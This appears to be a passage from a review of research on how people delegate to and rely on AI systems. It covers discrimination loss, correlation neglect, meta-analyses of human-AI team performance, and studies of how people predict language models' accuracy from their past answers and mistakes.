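| Always uses the AI | 75 | 75 | 15 | 0 |

Discrimination loss, rather than reliance loss, indicates weak metaknowledge, because reliance loss can arise even in people who know which items they find hard. They may misjudge the AI's accuracy, distrust it, or prefer to do the work themselves. Uniform overconfidence, which is poor calibration, also shows up as reliance loss. The enforced rule had a small effect in the Cologne experiments, as one would expect if most of people's loss there was discrimination loss.

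The last row of the table shows a weakness of the measure. Someone who always uses the AI has no discrimination loss, even if they have no metaknowledge, because they never choose between items. A low loss is informative only about people who use the AI on some items and not others.

The benchmark is also hard to estimate. When every item is a different piece of text, nobody can observe how often the AI is right on items just like it. Guo and colleagues set an upper bound by assuming the result of each item could have been known, and a lower bound by grouping similar items. The two bounds can be far apart. Suppose that in the example, the 40 disagreements can only be sorted into two groups of 20, with the AI right on 17 in the first and 8 in the second. The ideal decision-maker uses the AI only on the first group and scores 50 + 17 + 12 = 79. The person who scored 74 then falls short by 5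 instead of 16, though nearly all of that shortfall is still discrimination loss.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments, using the upper bound and checking their conclusions with the lower one. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by ever overruling it, so the experiment had little chance of finding a team that beat both. Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as its users on questions from the American law school admission test. Their teams beat both the people and the AI working alone, but explaining the AI's answers brought no further improvement, and the researchers suspected overreliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came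 from following the AI on the wrong questions, so warning people to trust it less would not have helped much.

### When the AI repeats what the person already knows

People can also do worse than the better party even when they know their own abilities perfectly. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) show this with a mathematical model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. The model doesn't cover delegation, because the worker forms an opinion, sees the AI's recommendation and then chooses between two options.

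In the model, the worker and the AI each hold some pieces of evidence, and some share of the AI's evidence overlaps with the worker's. Two parameters describe how the worker combines the two sets of evidence. Correlation awareness, from 0 to 1, is how much of the overlap the worker recognizes. Trust is the weight the worker gives the AI's evidence, divided by the weight a rational person with the same beliefs about the overlap would give it. A trust of 1 is rational, and anything lower is undertrust.

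The model expresses evidence as log odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up. A worker with no correlation awareness multiplies the AI's log odds by their trust, adds them to their own and picks the option the total favours. If a radiologist and a program both react to the same shadow on an X-ray, adding their log odds counts the shadow twice, and it may outweigh something only the radiologist noticed. A rational worker would give both sources less weight. If the two are equally capable and have an overlap of one half, each gets a weight of two thirds.

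Suppose a worker is 76% accurate alone, trusts the AI fully and doesn't recognize that 90% of the AI's evidence overlaps with their own. If the AI has less than 0.8 times as much evidence as the worker, its advice makes the worker less accurate. Between 0.8 and about 1.07 times, the worker and AI together are more accurate than either alone, and above that the AI alone is more accurate than the team. Halving the worker's trust lowers the first threshold from 0.8 to 0.6, because the worker then counts the shared evidence less than twice. So some undertrust can protect people, but it also means they benefit less from a strong AI.

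The harm in this example is slight. By the model's formula, the worker's accuracy never falls below about 75%. According to WebWire's press release about the research, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, teams with high overlap and high neglect do worse than either the human or the AI alone. But in the model, that can't happen to a worker with no correlation awareness, because whenever the advice lowers the worker's accuracy, the team is still more accurate than the AI.

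Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, an existing experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker gave an answer and a confidence rating, then saw the response of a language model, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. In the 2,199 usable cases, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%.

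The result looks less good when compared with the better of the human and the AI working alone. GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%, while workers who had its advice scored 85.1%. Workers with Llama's advice scored 79.5% and Llama alone scored 78.7%, which were too close to tell apart. Kong and colleagues estimate trust at 0.285, meaning that workers gave the AI's information about a quarter of the rational weight.

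That estimate may count as undertrust some cases in which workers simply couldn't tell which answers were reliable. The researchers measured the strength of GPT-4o's evidence on a question by running the model up to 50 times and counting how often it was right, but a worker saw only one response and couldn't know whether the others would have agreed. Workers also sided with GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements, so they didn't generally dismiss it.

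Kong and colleagues' data test correlation neglect, the other half of the model, only weakly. They estimate the overlap at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so there is little evidence to count twice. The data rule out a complete lack of awareness but are consistent with almost any other level of it.

Kong and colleagues also simulated a worker who always chose the answer more likely to be right, based on the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, the simulated worker chose the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements and scored 87.7%, which was 2.6 points more than the real workers but slightly less than GPT-4o alone. With Llama, it scored 1.4 points less than the real workers. Kong and colleagues think people could catch some of Llama's mistakes by reading its reasoning, which the simulated worker couldn't do.

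People who delegate give up the chance to read the AI's answer before deciding whether to rely on it. In Fok's survey of experiments on explanations, the human-AI team did better than either the person or the AI alone in all five cases where the explanation let people check the answer, for example by showing the route through a maze. Some of the discrimination loss in advice experiments therefore reflects how well people check answers, not their metaknowledge.

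### What the experiments show on average

The ChatBench result, in which people with AI did much better than people alone but no better than a strong AI, is typical. A 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each comparison as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

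The results varied widely. The combination outperformed both people and AI alone when people were the stronger party (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54). Combining the two led to losses on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options (−0.27) and gains on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or image (0.19). The gains come from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance.

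Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They point to experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

Part of this pattern could arise without any difference in judgement. Suppose someone tends to stick with their own answers, with a self-reliance of 0.8 and an AI reliance of 0.4. On the 100 items above, they get 50 + 12 + 10 = 72 right, three fewer than the AI. If the strengths are swapped, so that only the person is right on 25 items and only the AI on 15, the same person gets 50 + 20 + 6 = 76, one more than they would alone. Preferring one's own answer hurts accuracy when the AI is stronger but does little harm when it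 isn't. But this can't account for all of the gain on birds, because to rise from 81% to 90%, people must have corrected about half of their own mistakes.

The main limitation for studying delegation is that in more than 95% of the arrangements, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22) but far from statistically significant.

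Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read papers and extract the numbers. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the rest can show whether AI helped people but not whether people used it well. Results were better against both baselines when people and AI divided the work. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to test in future experiments, since studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

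The averages may also be low because participants had little chance to learn what the AI was good at. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 gave participants in any condition feedback on which answers were right. The typical participant did 30 items in one session without practice. Compared with the better of the human or the AI working alone, teams averaged −0.17 without feedback and 0.12 with it, but this difference could be due to chance. The difference was clearer when the AI also explained its answers (−0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it), though the 0.30 is based on only 24 comparisons.

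Berger and colleagues point out that none of these studies tested the effect of feedback by giving it to some participants and withholding it from others. Fügener and colleagues ran such a test and found no effect, but their participants got no explanations and had to decide whether to delegate before seeing the AI's answer.

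## Predicting a language model's next answer from its last one

People who delegate before seeing the AI's answer have to predict how well it will do. In the Cologne experiments the items were all photographs, and one figure, 77%, described the AI's performance fairly well. Language models are harder to predict because they respond to almost any request. Someone may ask one to fix a spreadsheet formula and then to explain a lease, knowing whether the formula worked but not how often the model gets leases right.

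In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people use a model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. Let *b*(*x* | *f*) be a person's estimate of the chance that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly. After the person sees how the model did on another question, *x*′, the estimate becomes *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*). They call this revised estimate, as a function of the two questions and the model's answer, the human generalization function. The change in belief is the revised estimate minus the first one. If someone gives a model a 60% chance on a question about metabolism, sees it get a chemistry question wrong and lowers the estimate to 40%, the change is −20 percentage points.

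People use these beliefs to decide what to give the model. In an ordinary test, the questions are fixed. If *p*(*x*) is the share of the test that question *x* makes up, and *t*(*x*) is 1 when the model gets it right and 0 when it doesn't, the model's score is the sum of *p*(*x*)*t*(*x*) over all questions. Vafa and colleagues replace *p*(*x*) with *h*(*x* | *f*), the share that question *x* makes up of the questions people would choose to give model *f*. A model that does at least as well as another on every question can't score lower on a fixed test, but it can score lower when people choose the questions for each model.

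### A better model that does worse

In the researchers' example, two models can answer every arithmetic question. Model 1 can do nothing else, while Model 2 can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. A user who tries Model 1 soon sees that it can only do arithmetic and uses it only for that. A user who sees Model 2 do multivariable calculus concludes that it can do all of mathematics and uses it for every math question.

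Suppose there are ten questions of each type, and the user alone would get 80% of the calculus questions right.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the user hands over | 10 | 30 |
| Right answers from the model | 10 | 20 |
| Model's accuracy on those questions | 100% | 67% |
| Right answers from the user on the rest | 16 | 0 |
| Total right out of 30 | 26 | 20 |

Vafa and colleagues compare the models' accuracy on the questions each model receives, 100% against 67%, which leaves out the questions the user answers. Model 2 produces twice as many right answers, and it hurts the user only because the user is good at calculus. A user who got half the calculus questions right would score 20 with either model, and a weaker one would do better with Model 2. If the user in the table knew about the gap in Model 2's abilities and answered the single-variable questions themselves, they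 would score 28.

The researchers also prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models if one is at least as good as the other on every question and neither is always right or always wrong. In the proof, a hypothetical user gives the better model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right. The proof doesn't show that a reversal is likely.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) is an economic model of the same problem, and it gives a formula for the value of the missing knowledge. Each task *x* has an error level σ²(*x*), and the user should rely on the AI when this is below *q*, the level at which the user's alternative is just as good. Compared with using the AI for everything, knowing the error on each task is worth the average of σ²(*x*)/*q* − 1 over all tasks, counting tasks where the AI is good enough as zero. In the calculus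 example, only the single-variable questions would add to this average.

### The survey

Vafa and colleagues recruited English speakers on Prolific, a website for paid studies, and paid them a flat $2.50 for about 12 minutes' work. For each of 15 pairs of questions, participants read one question and estimated how likely a large language model was to get it right. Then they saw how a model had done on the other question and could revise their estimate. The researchers didn't name the model.

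The 16,347 questions came from two collections used to test language models. MMLU supplied 57 tasks, ranging from law to high school chemistry, and BIG-Bench Hard, which contains puzzles meant to be difficult for language models, supplied 22. The dataset has 18,972 examples, of which 18,480 are single judgements. The researchers set aside the other 492 for testing. For each of these, at least eight people judged the same pair, and the majority decided whether it counted as a change of belief.

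When the researchers paired questions at random, most people didn't change their estimate. That is often sensible, since a model's correct answer about a sitcom is little help in predicting whether it can do arithmetic. But it makes random pairs an inefficient way to study how beliefs change, so the researchers ran the survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and included more of those pairs in the next stage. The dataset therefore contains more changes of belief than random pairs would have produced.

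### Which answers changed people's minds

The researchers then had BERT make predictions for 10,000 random pairs of questions, first assuming the language model had answered the earlier question correctly and then assuming it had answered incorrectly. The average predicted chance that a person would revise their estimate was 0.32 after a right answer and 0.46 after a wrong one. Participants also revised their estimates more often after wrong answers. Both figures may be somewhat high for random pairs because of the data BERT was trained on, and they measure only whether people revise an estimate, not by how much.

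One likely reason for the asymmetry is that someone who expects a right answer learns little from getting one. Another is that people assume questions are as hard for the model as for themselves. In one example, a right answer to a simple question about colour did little to raise people's confidence that the model could answer a hard chemistry question, while a wrong answer lowered it.

The researchers tested how well BERT could predict people's reactions on the 492 pairs of questions they had set aside. It reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.81, which means that, given one pair that changed most people's estimates and one that didn't, it gave the first a higher score 81% of the time. Predicting only from whether the earlier answer was right gave an AUC of 0.60, and adding whether the two questions came from the same task raised it to 0.69. The text of the questions therefore improved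 the predictions, which means that people generalize in partly similar ways.

The 0.81 probably overstates how well BERT would do on ordinary pairs, because the test pairs came from the extremes, which are easier to tell apart. The researchers took two thirds of the test pairs from the 1% that their system rated most likely to change beliefs and one third from the 1% it rated least likely. Yet only 43% of the pairs changed the majority's estimate, so at least a third of those from the top 1% did not.

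GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, scored only 0.64 on the same task. The researchers suggest that larger models may lose some of the information needed to predict how people generalize. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because BERT was trained on all 18,480 judgements and GPT-4 was given ten examples.

### When mistakes are expensive

Suppose a right answer from a language model is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −α. A person who thinks the model has a chance *b* of being right expects to gain by delegating the question if *b* is greater than α(1 − *b*), that is, if *b* is above α/(1 + α). This threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

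For each question, the score is *b* if the model gets it right and α(1 − *b*) if it gets it wrong. A person therefore earns credit for believing in the model where it succeeds and for doubting it where it fails, and doubt counts for more as α rises. The researchers divide the total by the highest total possible, which puts every score between 0 and 1. These are the results for four of the eight models:

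| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Alpaca ranks last of the eight models at the 50% threshold but first at 99%, while GPT-4 drops from first to last. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence and lead them to use the models too much when mistakes have serious consequences.

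The gap behind that conclusion is very small. GPT-4 trails Alpaca by 0.013 at 99%, but it leads by 0.103 at 50% and is still ahead at 90%. The scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the researchers give no margin of error. A different scoring formula also puts GPT-4 last at 99%, but it uses the same estimated beliefs, so it adds little independent support.

It also isn't clear that the gap would change anyone's decision. Because wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones, the score is almost entirely the average doubt about questions the model gets wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that the estimated belief that it would answer those questions correctly averaged about 62%, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. Someone who required 99% certainty before delegating, and whose beliefs were anywhere near 60%, would not delegate to either model.

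The beliefs in this test are estimates too. No participant judged GPT-4 or Alpaca on these pairs, and nobody chose which questions to give the models. The researchers used BERT to predict whether a person would change their mind, and estimated the revised belief from the average beliefs that survey participants reported after right and wrong answers. A better model can attract misplaced confidence because it gets the earlier question right more often, which raises the estimated belief about the next question whether or not the model can answer it.

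The survey contains real cases of this mistake. After Llama-2 (70B) correctly worked out how much of an extra dollar people would spend, participants thought it more likely to get a basic arithmetic question right, but it got the question wrong. It also kept track of who was playing where in one football puzzle but failed on an almost identically worded one.

### Predicting people and predicting models

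People may make these mistakes because they reason about language models as they would about other people. Vafa and colleagues tested this in a small extra experiment with high school chemistry questions and logic puzzles. They told participants that some answers came from people and some from AI, but not which. For 585 pairs of questions, they then compared participants' beliefs about whether the same person or model would get the other question right with whether it did.

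Participants predicted people's answers better than language models' answers. When they were at least 70% sure that an answer would be right, or that it would be wrong, they were correct more often if the answer came from a person. Higher confidence in a language model didn't clearly go with better performance by the model. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports this as a general finding that people predict humans well and language models poorly, but the experiment covered only two kinds of question, and the human answers came from 15 people.

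*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to expect a correct answer to be weaker evidence of understanding from a language model than from a person. A few exam questions can test a person's grasp of a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of familiar ways, and well-chosen questions rule those out. The same questions are a valid test of a language model only if it misunderstands concepts in the same ways. The paper finds that models often misunderstand them in other ways, and that they can answer the key questions correctly without understanding the concept. A user who sees a model explain a concept correctly and then trusts it to apply that concept is assuming that its misunderstandings are like a person's.

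### Later tests

All eight models are long superseded, and later studies have tested parts of the idea instead of repeating the survey with newer models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) comes closest, though it too used GPT-4. Hong and Roth showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one. The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did best, at 82%, when the second question only changed a word such as "all" to "some". They were right only 36% of the time when the second question contradicted an assumption in the first, for instance by supposing that France had a president instead of a king.

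The volunteers also made predictions after reading GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Accuracy rose to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth see this as evidence that explanations help people understand the model. But confidence rose far more than accuracy did, which could easily make people worse at deciding what to delegate.

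Vafa and colleagues showed people only one earlier answer, and more evidence might be expected to help. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. So when the success rate they had seen fell from 90% to 50%, a drop of 44%, their bids fell by only 22%. People did respond to the evidence, but much less than it warranted. (It made no significant difference whether the failures were on easy or hard diagrams.)

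Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tracked people's beliefs for longer. Each of their 240 participants did ten items of grammar checking, ten of travel planning and ten of answering questions about pictures. For every item, they chose whether to answer it themselves or delegate it to an AI, then learned the right answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right. The AI was a script that was right on 30% of the grammar items, 60% of the travel items and 90% of the picture questions.

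Delegation depended on these beliefs, as Vafa and colleagues had assumed, but also on people's confidence in themselves. The odds of delegating were about a fifth higher when confidence in the AI was ten points higher, and about a seventh lower when self-confidence was ten points higher. So people don't decide solely by whether they think the AI's chance of success passes a threshold.

Beliefs also carried over between tasks. People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate about three points higher, even though the AI's accuracy on the two was unrelated. Biswas and colleagues call this irrational, which seems too harsh, because participants didn't know that the accuracies were unrelated, and a system that is good at one thing is often good at another. The assumption is a problem when people keep it despite the evidence.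 In an earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's different abilities to be closely related even after seeing that they weren't.

Within each task, people revised their estimates about half as far as they should have by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. For example, someone might hold an estimate of 60% as firmly as if they had seen the AI get six answers out of ten right. After one more wrong answer, the estimate should fall to six out of eleven, or about 55%. A person who moves half as far would lower it only to about 57%.

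Few people made such half-sized revisions. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed the same data and found that 67.3% of estimates didn't change after feedback. Those that did change moved about as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. Vafa and colleagues had also found that most estimates didn't change, but their random pairs were mostly unrelated, whereas here each answer was direct evidence about the next item of the same kind. Some people may have changed their minds slightly without bothering to move the slider. Those who never moved it during a task's 30 items ended about 30 points from the AI's true accuracy on average, as far off as they began. The others started just as far off and ended about 21 points away.

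## Judging AI by what people find difficult

Vafa and colleagues' human generalization function describes how people's estimates change after they see an AI answer a question, but not what rule people might be following. In *Human Learning about AI*, the economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) suggest that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI too, a habit they call human projection.

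What people find difficult is a good guide to what another person can do. A teacher who has seen a pupil solve a quadratic equation can safely assume that the pupil can add fractions. An AI system's strengths may not follow the same order, and a user who assumes they do may delegate easy items that the AI gets wrong and keep hard ones that it would get right.

### Why an easy mistake weighs so much

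Dreyfuss and Raux assume that people think of anyone they judge as having a single level of ability in a subject, and of each question as having a single level of difficulty. In this model, the chance of a right answer rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Designers of school tests use the same kind of model to score pupils.

Suppose a teacher thinks a new pupil is as likely to be strong as weak. Strong pupils get 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, and weak pupils get 80% and 20% right. After one answer, Bayes' rule gives the following:

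| What the teacher sees | Chance that the pupil is strong |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| Right answer to an easy question | 55% |
| Right answer to a hard question | 75% |
| Wrong answer to a hard question | 33% |
| Wrong answer to an easy question | 9% |

Weak pupils miss easy questions ten times as often as strong pupils do, but they miss hard ones only twice as often, so an easy mistake says much more about the pupil. (The paper's formal condition on failures has its inequality the wrong way round, which would make hard mistakes the more telling ones. Its predictions need the version in this example, which is also how the standard test models behave.)

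People can see how hard a question is for other people but not how hard it is for an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore assume that people estimate the difficulty for an AI as λ times the difficulty for people plus (1 − λ) times the actual difficulty for the AI. Someone with a λ of 1 projects fully, judging difficulty for the AI entirely by difficulty for people. If an AI gets 80% of questions right whether they are easy or hard for people, missing an easy question is no worse a sign than missing a hard one, but someone who projects fully will treat it as worse, as a teacher would with a student.

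### Predicting answers to school mathematics questions

To test whether people project, Dreyfuss and Raux needed questions whose difficulty for people did little to predict whether an AI would answer them correctly. They took 414 multiple-choice questions, ranging from fourth grade to high school level, from TIMSS, an international school mathematics test. They measured each question's difficulty as the share of adults recruited online who got it wrong, with an average of about 42 answers per question.

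ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, answered each question once in August 2023. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people. It missed about one in five questions at every level of difficulty, and it did worse than people on the easiest ones.

The researchers then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Participants tried ten questions themselves and gave the percentage chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, had got each one right.

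| | Predicting a person | Predicting ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 64% | 80% |
| Estimate for the easiest questions | about 85% | about 90% |
| Estimate for the hardest questions | about 30% | about 65% |
| Change in estimate when 10 points more people get a question wrong | −6.5 points | −3.2 points |
| Actual change in success | −10 points | about −1 point |

The actual change for ChatGPT is too small to distinguish from zero. People's average estimate for ChatGPT was almost exactly right, but they overestimated it on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones. They were also too sure of it, since 43% of the estimates for ChatGPT were exactly 100%, compared with 14% of the estimates for a person.

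Only some of these errors would lead to bad delegation. On the hardest questions, people estimated that ChatGPT would be right 65% of the time, when it was right about 80% of the time. Both figures are far above a typical person's score, so ChatGPT is the better choice either way. On the easiest questions, people estimated 90% for ChatGPT and 85% for a random person, but ChatGPT scored about 80% and people scored over 90%. Anyone relying on those estimates would have wrongly chosen ChatGPT.

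Difficulty affected predictions about ChatGPT half as much as predictions about people. Participants may have only partly projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT, or they may have thought of it as someone very good at mathematics, who would struggle less with hard questions. Dreyfuss and Raux support the second explanation by pointing to the tenth of participants most optimistic about other people. This group's estimates for people fell by 3.5 points for every 10 points of difficulty, nearly the same as estimates for ChatGPT. This is weak support, because anyone who gives high estimates throughout will show only a small decline as difficulty rises.

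The researchers also tested how people react to a single answer. Participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of answering a hard question correctly, saw whether it had got a different question right, which was either very easy or very hard, and then estimated again. In the researchers' regression, a right answer raised estimates by about 13 points more when the question was hard than when it was easy. A wrong answer lowered them by about 5 points more when the question was easy than when it was hard.

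ChatGPT's failure on an easy question had a smaller effect than its success on a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people also predict its performance on a question from its performance on similar ones. The question participants made predictions about was always hard, so ChatGPT's performance on another hard question may have seemed more relevant than its performance on an easy one. That would strengthen the effect of success on a hard question and partly hide the effect of failure on an easy one.

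Judging an AI by what people find hard may be a sensible starting point for new users, who know little about how it works and need time to learn its record on each type of task. Dreyfuss and Raux don't call this projection a mistake. The harm depends on how far the AI's pattern of difficulty differs from people's and on whether users notice the difference.

### Why projection leads to all or nothing

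Someone who judges AI entirely by what people find difficult sees it as a person of higher or lower ability. More able people do better on easy and hard tasks alike, so someone with this view would expect the AI to be better than people at everything or at nothing, and would see no reason to divide the work.

Suppose people succeed on 78% of the easy tasks in a job and 23% of the hard ones, while an AI succeeds on 66% of both. The best arrangement is to give the AI only the hard tasks. Suppose a manager starts there but assumes that the same tasks are easy and hard for the AI as for people. The manager will see the AI do far better than people on the hard tasks, conclude that it is more capable overall, and give it the easy tasks too. The AI then does worse than people on the easy tasks, but its lead on the hard ones is larger, so the single level of ability that best fits all its results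 is still higher than people's. The manager therefore leaves everything to the AI.

A manager who starts out believing that the AI is useless never gives it any work, so they never see a result that could change their mind. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that with full projection, only these two extremes are stable. They are the only Berk-Nash equilibria, a term from economic theory for choices that are best given a belief that itself fits the results of those choices as well as it can.

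A manager will keep giving the AI every task only if it is good enough overall. With the simplest of the curves that test designers use, and equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, it has to get more right in total than people do. In the example, people get 101 right out of 200 tasks, half of them easy and half hard. An AI that succeeds on 40% of each type gets only 80 right, so a manager who projects would end up not using it at all, although it is 17 percentage points better than people on the hard tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that as AI improves, projection first delays its use and then leads people to use it even for tasks they do better themselves.

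### Sixty choices between a person and an AI

The researchers tested this with the same success rates. Participants saw 60 mathematics problems, half "blue" (easy for people) and half "green" (hard). For each, they chose whether a random person or the AI would solve it, learned whether their choice had succeeded, and earned 3 cents if it had. They then made a final choice for ten problems of each type, with up to $2 at stake. Participants solved no problems themselves, so the experiment tested their beliefs about the AI and other people, not how well they judged their own ability.

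One group of 59 used an AI called "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group of 58 used the same AI presented as a "black box", without human features. Dreyfuss and Raux expected people to project less onto the black box.

| Final choice | Expected right answers out of 20 | Chosen with "Morgan" | Chosen with the black box |
|---|---|---|---|
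| AI does everything | 13.2 | 34% | 15% |
| AI does only the hard problems | 14.4 | 55% | 73% |
| AI does nothing, or only the easy problems | 10.1 or 8.9 | 11% | 12% |

Fewer people gave everything to the black box than to Morgan, and nearly all of the difference was made up by more people choosing the best division. However, most participants chose that division even with Morgan, which they would not have done if they had judged the AI entirely by what people find difficult. Most people seem to have learned that the AI was better at one type of item than the other after seeing thirty results for each, but the types were marked in different colours, which doesn't happen in everyday use.

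Giving everything to the AI meant only 1.2 fewer right answers out of 20, while ignoring it would have meant 4.3 fewer. The researchers chose the success rates to make overuse as likely as possible, so the 34% doesn't show how common overuse is elsewhere.

The improvement with the black box also rests on a small sample. An earlier version, with 309 participants, found the same drop in the share who gave the AI everything, as the researchers had predicted, but no rise in the share who chose the best division. Dreyfuss and Raux found that many participants had misjudged which problems people found hard. They then labelled the blue problems as grade-school level and the green ones as high-school level before collecting the second sample. The evidence is therefore stronger for the drop than for the rise.

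The neutral presentation may also have lowered people's expectations of the AI in general. Someone with slightly lower expectations would stop using it first on the easy problems, where people are strong, and so arrive at the best division of work without changing their ideas about difficulty. Two checks count against this explanation. The effect remained after controlling for people's initial expectations, and people's estimates for the two types of problem were less closely linked to each other for the black box than for Morgan. One would expect a close link from people who credit the AI with a single ability.

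### Strange mistakes by a parenting chatbot

Besides projecting difficulty onto an AI, people may assume that two questions that mean the same to them mean the same to the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey compares a user's question with a set of questions that have approved answers, and shows the answer to the closest match. When the match is wrong, the user gets sound advice on a different question.

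Some of these mistakes look stranger than others. When asked for the best brand of car seat, Dewey might explain where to install one or discuss the best baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake.

The researchers picked five pairs of exchanges from about 2,200 real ones. In each pair, users had asked the same thing in different words and received useless answers. Parents rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless but one as a much more reasonable misunderstanding. The researchers then showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were reasonable misunderstandings for one group and strange ones for the other.

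Participants' estimates of how often the chatbot Dewey answers correctly fell 80% more after they saw strange mistakes than after they saw reasonable ones, and their trust fell 75% more. When offered a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used Dewey, but these percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people.

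Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that people read too much into strange mistakes, since Dewey usually gives useful answers and measures similarity differently from people. Their conclusion assumes that a strange mistake doesn't signal a higher chance of further mistakes, and the experiment doesn't test that assumption. The experiment does show that two equally useless answers can have different effects on whether people use an AI again.

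In an interview for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux suggested that developers could take into account during training that some mistakes damage trust more than others. Doing so would make people more willing to use the AI. But it might not help them delegate better, because they could trust the AI more than its accuracy justifies if its remaining mistakes all look reasonable.

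Anthis and colleagues found no clear difference in people's bids for a drawing tool after it failed on simple diagrams rather than complex ones. They had expected the simple failures to lower bids more, partly because of Dreyfuss and Raux's work. Participants' stated opinion of AI's usefulness did fall more after the simple failures. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI also bid less after seeing it fail on all five simple diagrams.

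One study suggests that people mind strange behaviour less when they can predict it. People don't expect a calculator to resemble a person, but they know what it can do. In the experiment, a tool that failed on the simplest diagrams was about as easy to understand as one that failed on the most complex, while Dewey's users couldn't see any pattern in its mistakes.

### One ability or several

The all-or-nothing argument also assumes that people credit an AI with a single ability. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or an AI. The researchers chose AI models that scored nearly the same as the human partners on each topic.

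A third of the participants never learned any scores. On average, they expected an AI partner to beat them by 3 points out of 12 and a human partner to beat them by 0.8. The others learned both scores after every set. After all 16 sets, they still put an accurate AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person.

Participants who got feedback noticed that their partner was better at some topics than others. A statistical model with a separate ability for each topic predicted their estimates better than one with a single ability, which is evidence against the strict version of the assumption. But they believed that an AI's abilities in different topics were much more closely correlated than a person's, although the two kinds of partner hardly differed in this respect. When a weak AI did worse than they had expected, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics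 and video games, where their first estimates had already been too low.

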